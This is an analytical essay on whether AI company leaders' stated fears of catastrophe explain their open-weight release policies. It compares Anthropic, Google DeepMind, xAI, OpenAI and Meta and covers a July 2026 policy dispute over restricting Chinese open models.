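How strongly a leader warns about AI is evidently a poor guide to what the company does with its model weights. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of things going really badly with AI at 25% in September 2025, and his company has never published the weights of a general-purpose model. Elon Musk said in March 2024 that there was a 10% or 20% chance of AI ending humanity, and his company, xAI, published the weights of such a model for the first time that same month. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind won't give a number, though he calls the risk non-zero and probably not negligible. His company publishes the weights of small models and keeps those of its large ones closed.

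### Anthropic

Anthropic has published datasets and research tools, but nothing that would let anyone run its Claude models independently. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, wrote that the company had so far refused to release any open-weight model. Anthropic therefore has no open-weight model to compare with its best closed model or to test by fine-tuning.

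Amodei's stated reason is that a developer can't revoke or update weights after releasing them. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributed the discovery partly to Anthropic's oversight of the system Claude runs on.

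Anthropic treats the theft of its weights as a safety problem. When it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tightened security around the weights because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic would have a commercial reason to guard its weights even if it had no fear of AI, because it sells access to Claude. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

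Revenue doesn't so easily explain why Anthropic hasn't published a small model, or an old one such as Claude 2 from 2023. Customers have better options now, so Anthropic would lose very little, and Amodei says that harmless open models are good for everyone. One reason may be that he doesn't think openness matters much. He told the *Big Technology* podcast in July 2025 that he considered it a red herring, because people still need expensive computers to run a large model and he cares only about how good a rival's model is. Anthropic may also want to avoid setting a precedent, or may have other uses for its engineers' time.

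### Google DeepMind

Google published the weights of the first Gemma models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, in February 2024. Gemma 3 followed in March 2025, in sizes up to 27 billion parameters. In its technical report, Google rated the largest as comparable to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a closed model that it had announced 13 months earlier and that customers paid to use. Within two weeks of releasing Gemma 3, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, and kept its weights closed.

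Google tested Gemma 3 with multiple-choice questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and reported that the model had little knowledge of them. This result is more useful than a refusal rate, because removing a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge it lacks. But Google did not report a test like OpenAI's for gpt-oss, which trained the model on such material to see how much it could learn.

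Under the Gemma 3 licence, Google reserves the right to restrict use of the model "remotely or otherwise", but it has no practical way to restrict use of a copy on a disconnected laptop.

Hassabis's proposals for regulation resemble Amodei's. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that on 14 July 2026 he called for an industry-funded, federally overseen standards body to test the most advanced models before release. The tests would be voluntary at first and could later become binding. Mint reported that he also wanted open-model developers to join discussions about regulation. He doesn't seem to consider open weights unacceptable in themselves, which is consistent with Google DeepMind's release of Gemma.

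Small open models also suit Google's business. They can run on phones, they attract programmers, and Google's cloud service earns money by hosting open models, including other companies'. Google might well have released Gemma's weights and withheld Gemini's even if it cared only about profit.

### xAI

Musk had been warning about AI for a decade before he founded xAI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and he announced xAI that July. When he gave his estimate of 10% or 20% in March 2024, he added that he thought the probable benefits outweighed the danger.

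On 29 February 2024, Elon Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its promise to develop AI openly. Eleven days later he said xAI would open-source Grok within the week, and on 17 March it published Grok-1, a model with 314 billion parameters. The lawsuit gave Musk a strong reason to publish a model regardless of his views on extinction risk, because he would have looked hypocritical criticizing OpenAI's closed models while making only closed models himself.

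Grok-1 was also the basis of the chatbot xAI was then selling, so xAI is the only one of these three companies to have published something close to its best model. (It announced an improved version, Grok-1.5, eleven days after the release.) Grok-1 was not very dangerous by the standards of the time. In xAI's comparison, it scored 73% on a broad test of academic knowledge, and GPT-4 scored 86%. xAI published the raw model, before the training that turned it into a chatbot, so it had hardly any refusals for an attacker to remove.

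In February 2025, Musk said that xAI would publish each model once its successor was fully established, and that Grok 2 would follow when Grok 3 was stable, probably within a few months. xAI published Grok 2.5 six months later, on 23 August 2025, less than three weeks after gpt-oss came out. Musk described it as xAI's best model of the previous year. By then, xAI's closed flagship was Grok 4, two generations newer. Musk promised that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, around February 2026, but xAI appears to have missed that date.

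xAI didn't report fine-tuning either model for misuse. A developer might reasonably skip an expensive test on a year-old model that is weaker than several already available, but publishing even a simple biology test would have cost xAI little. Of the companies compared here, the one whose leader gives explicit odds of human extinction has published the least evidence that its open models are safe.

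Musk could still believe what he says. He has long worried about a single company controlling the most powerful AI, and has said he helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Someone with that fear could see open weights as a protection, as Mark Zuckerberg does. But that fear would have given Musk more reason to publish Grok 4 than Grok 2.5, and under his schedule xAI released each model only once it was no longer worth much to the company.

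### The dispute of July 2026

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all had to take a position on open weights in the summer of 2026. After Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, US officials began discussing whether to restrict Chinese open models. They accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training a model on Fable's outputs. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarised reporting by The New York Times.

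The day after the launch, Dean Ball wrote on X that a world dominated by open-weight models would probably end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public good. Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, had joined OpenAI earlier that month as head of strategic futures. He argued that nobody could finance the next generation of models if most people used ones they didn't pay for. According to News Anyway, he also suggested that the administration's best move would be to create "regulatory risk" around Chinese models, for example through a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible backdoors, which might scare banks away from them.

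David Sacks, by then a White House adviser, read this as a confession and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Ball replied that he had made a prediction, not a recommendation, and that he supported open models up to the point where AI became too dangerous. He and OpenAI said he had been speaking for himself.

Ball did mention risk, saying he was surprised that China allowed the release of such good models. But he also complained that open models were "decelerationist" because they discouraged investment in AI. This is a strange complaint from anyone who fears superintelligence, since slower investment would leave more time to make it safe. His posts are evidence that at least one person on OpenAI's policy team worried about the business. They are weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders thought, because the leaders had hired him only weeks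 before and publicly distanced themselves from what he wrote.

On 24 July a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signatories argued that open models make AI cheaper, increase competition and give customers control of their own data. They conceded that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought defenders needed models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

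Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists Meta among its 25 original signatories. OpenAI and Google were not on that list, but both signed over the following weekend, after people had begun to ask why they were missing. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has a longer list, which had passed 270 names by 3 August and includes SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had absorbed xAI. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that the combined AI business, SpaceXAI, was a founding member of an alliance that Nvidia launched on 27 July to promote open models for security work.

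Signing the letter committed these companies to almost nothing. If defenders need models as capable as the attackers', OpenAI, Google and SpaceX could publish their own best models, but none offered to. Companies that sell chips, rent out computers or build products on other people's models had the most to gain from the letter. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, thought some of the concern was probably genuine but that everyone weighing in had a business interest in preventing a ban. She suggested that OpenAI might be worried mainly about the government deciding which models companies could offer, since OpenAI had already had to work closely with officials before launching GPT-5.6 Sol.

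Four days after the letter, employees of AI companies published another, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Within a week, OpenAI had endorsed open weights and its chief scientist had called for work on ways to slow the most advanced AI. These positions are compatible if the danger lies in future systems.

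### Why Anthropic refused to sign

Amodei wrote in a post published by Anthropic on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good, because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would achieve little, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that a ban would protect companies like his from competition, but said that this had never been his goal.

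His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether China publishes its weights, since the worst model might be one that it trains in secret for its army. The same fear gives Anthropic a reason apart from terrorism to keep Claude closed, because publishing Claude's weights would also give the model to every government.

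His secondary concerns were misuse by criminals or terrorists and models that behave in ways their developers didn't intend. He thought open models might be riskier than closed ones in these areas, but wanted tests to determine by how much. He proposed three measures: keeping advanced chips out of China, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt from the tests.

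He agreed with much of the industry letter, including its claims about access, competition and customer control. He refused to sign because he didn't accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a vaccine campaign takes years even if it goes well. The letter's examples came from cybersecurity, where a defender with a good model can find a flaw and fix it the same day. Both sides could be right about their own field, which is a reason to test models separately in each.

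Critics thought Amodei was asking for an indirect ban on open models, and Masnick's headline accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes them good. The criticism has some merit. If an open and a closed model could each help a novice make a pathogen, the closed model's developer could pass the test by adding monitoring and blocking the dangerous requests. The open model's developer couldn't, so the rule would stop only the open release. Amodei could answer that this reflects a real difference in risk, and that better methods might let open models pass. He cited research by Anthropic and the firm AE Studio on modular training as one such method. Anthropic would gain commercially from the rule either way.

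The chip and distillation measures would also weaken Chinese competitors. Amodei has supported these measures for years and gives a security reason for each, but an executive with only commercial motives would want them just as much.

Anthropic lost some goodwill by refusing to sign. Google and OpenAI showed how easily a company with closed models could end the criticism, but Anthropic chose to explain its disagreement in detail instead. This is evidence that Amodei holds the view he expressed, but only modest evidence, because Anthropic depends heavily on selling access to closed models and so had less reason than Google to praise open ones.

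### The reported lobbying

The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying the government to restrict Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* repeated the claim and added that cheaper Chinese models were putting pressure on both companies' prices. The Times later reported, based on conversations with more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials, that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta had organised against the two companies. The executives feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would persuade the White House and lock in their lead.

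OpenAI told the Times that open and closed models both had a role, and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework, not a case against openness. The statement, as The Decoder relays it, doesn't address whether OpenAI had lobbied for restrictions. Anthropic declined to comment. Amodei had already denied seeking a ban on open models as a category, but a company could truthfully say that and still ask for sanctions on a Chinese developer it accused of distilling its models.

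OpenAI's signature is also compatible with the report, because the letter doesn't mention China and its signatories accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" were a legitimate concern. OpenAI could have pressed for action against Moonshot without contradicting the letter.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), published two days before the letter, gives the report some independent support. It described both companies as warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models, though warning officials about a risk is not the same as asking them for restrictions. Anthropic's official disclosures are less helpful. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that the company spent nearly $2 million on lobbying between April and June, on subjects that included export controls, cybersecurity and safety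 standards. That period ended before K3 appeared, and a list of subjects doesn't show what the lobbyists asked for.

The Times's account relies partly on industry sources, some of whose companies had a stake in the dispute, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. Even so, both companies probably encouraged some kind of action against Chinese developers, because both had publicly accused those developers of distillation. It is less clear that they asked for limits on open weights as such. By August the administration had set aside its plans for now and was focusing on making American models more competitive.

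Even if the report is right, it doesn't show that either company's warnings are insincere. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with cyberattacks in government tests, so someone worried about either misuse or prices had good reason to want limits on it. An American open model of the same strength would be a better test of sincerity, because misuse would be just as likely but sanctions and chip controls wouldn't apply. The testing Amodei has proposed would cover such a model.

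### Belief, business and capability

| Developer | Leader's view of catastrophe | General-purpose weights published | Compared with its best closed model at the time | Reported fine-tuning for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the 2023 statement | GPT-2, gpt-oss | gpt-oss was weaker | Yes, for gpt-oss |
| Anthropic | Amodei: 25% chance of things going really badly | None | No open model to compare | No open model to test |
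| Google DeepMind | Hassabis: risk is non-zero | Gemma series | Gemma 3 was about a year behind | No |
| xAI | Musk: 10% or 20% chance of human extinction | Grok-1, Grok 2.5 | Grok-1 was close, Grok 2.5 two generations behind | No |
| Meta | Zuckerberg long dismissive, later more cautious | Llama series, Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open | Llama 3.1 was its best, the Muse releases were weaker | Not for Llama 3.1 |

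Three of the four developers whose leaders warn of catastrophe have published weights. This count is almost useless for estimating the share of such developers that publish, because even if the four were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from 19% to 99%. They aren't a random sample, and three of them share a history and many of the same arguments, since Musk co-founded OpenAI before founding xAI and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Meta, the only developer in the comparison whose leaders didn't warn of catastrophe, has also published weights.

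The strength of a leader's warnings is the worst explanation for the release policies in the table. Amodei and Musk give similar odds of catastrophe, but xAI has released model weights and Anthropic has not. The content of their warnings explains the difference slightly better, since Amodei worries that someone could use a downloaded model to build weapons, while Musk has worried more about who controls AI. But Hassabis also worries about misuse, and Google still releases the weights of its Gemma models.

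Axios observed that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. Meta and Google have large advertising revenues and can afford to give models away. xAI was trying to catch up and had a lawsuit to fight. Anthropic depends most on selling access to its models and has published no weights. OpenAI fits this pattern less well because it also sells access but still published gpt-oss, although it lost little by doing so.

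These four companies' choices of which models to publish are consistent with selection by capability. Apart from Grok-1, every open model they have published since 2024 was clearly weaker than the developer's best. This pattern, like OpenAI's own record, is equally consistent with fear of the strongest models and with a wish to keep charging for them. None of the companies has publicly provided a clear case that distinguishes the two motives.

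Anthropic's decision to keep Claude's weights closed is as ambiguous as OpenAI's release, because it fits both a fear of catastrophe and Anthropic's commercial interests. Its support for regulation is somewhat better evidence that the fear is sincere. In July 2026 it backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, public reports of the results, and penalties for companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. Anthropic would have had to pay for the tests and publish results that might embarrass it, though a company worth almost a trillion dollars could bear the expense more easily than most of its rivals.
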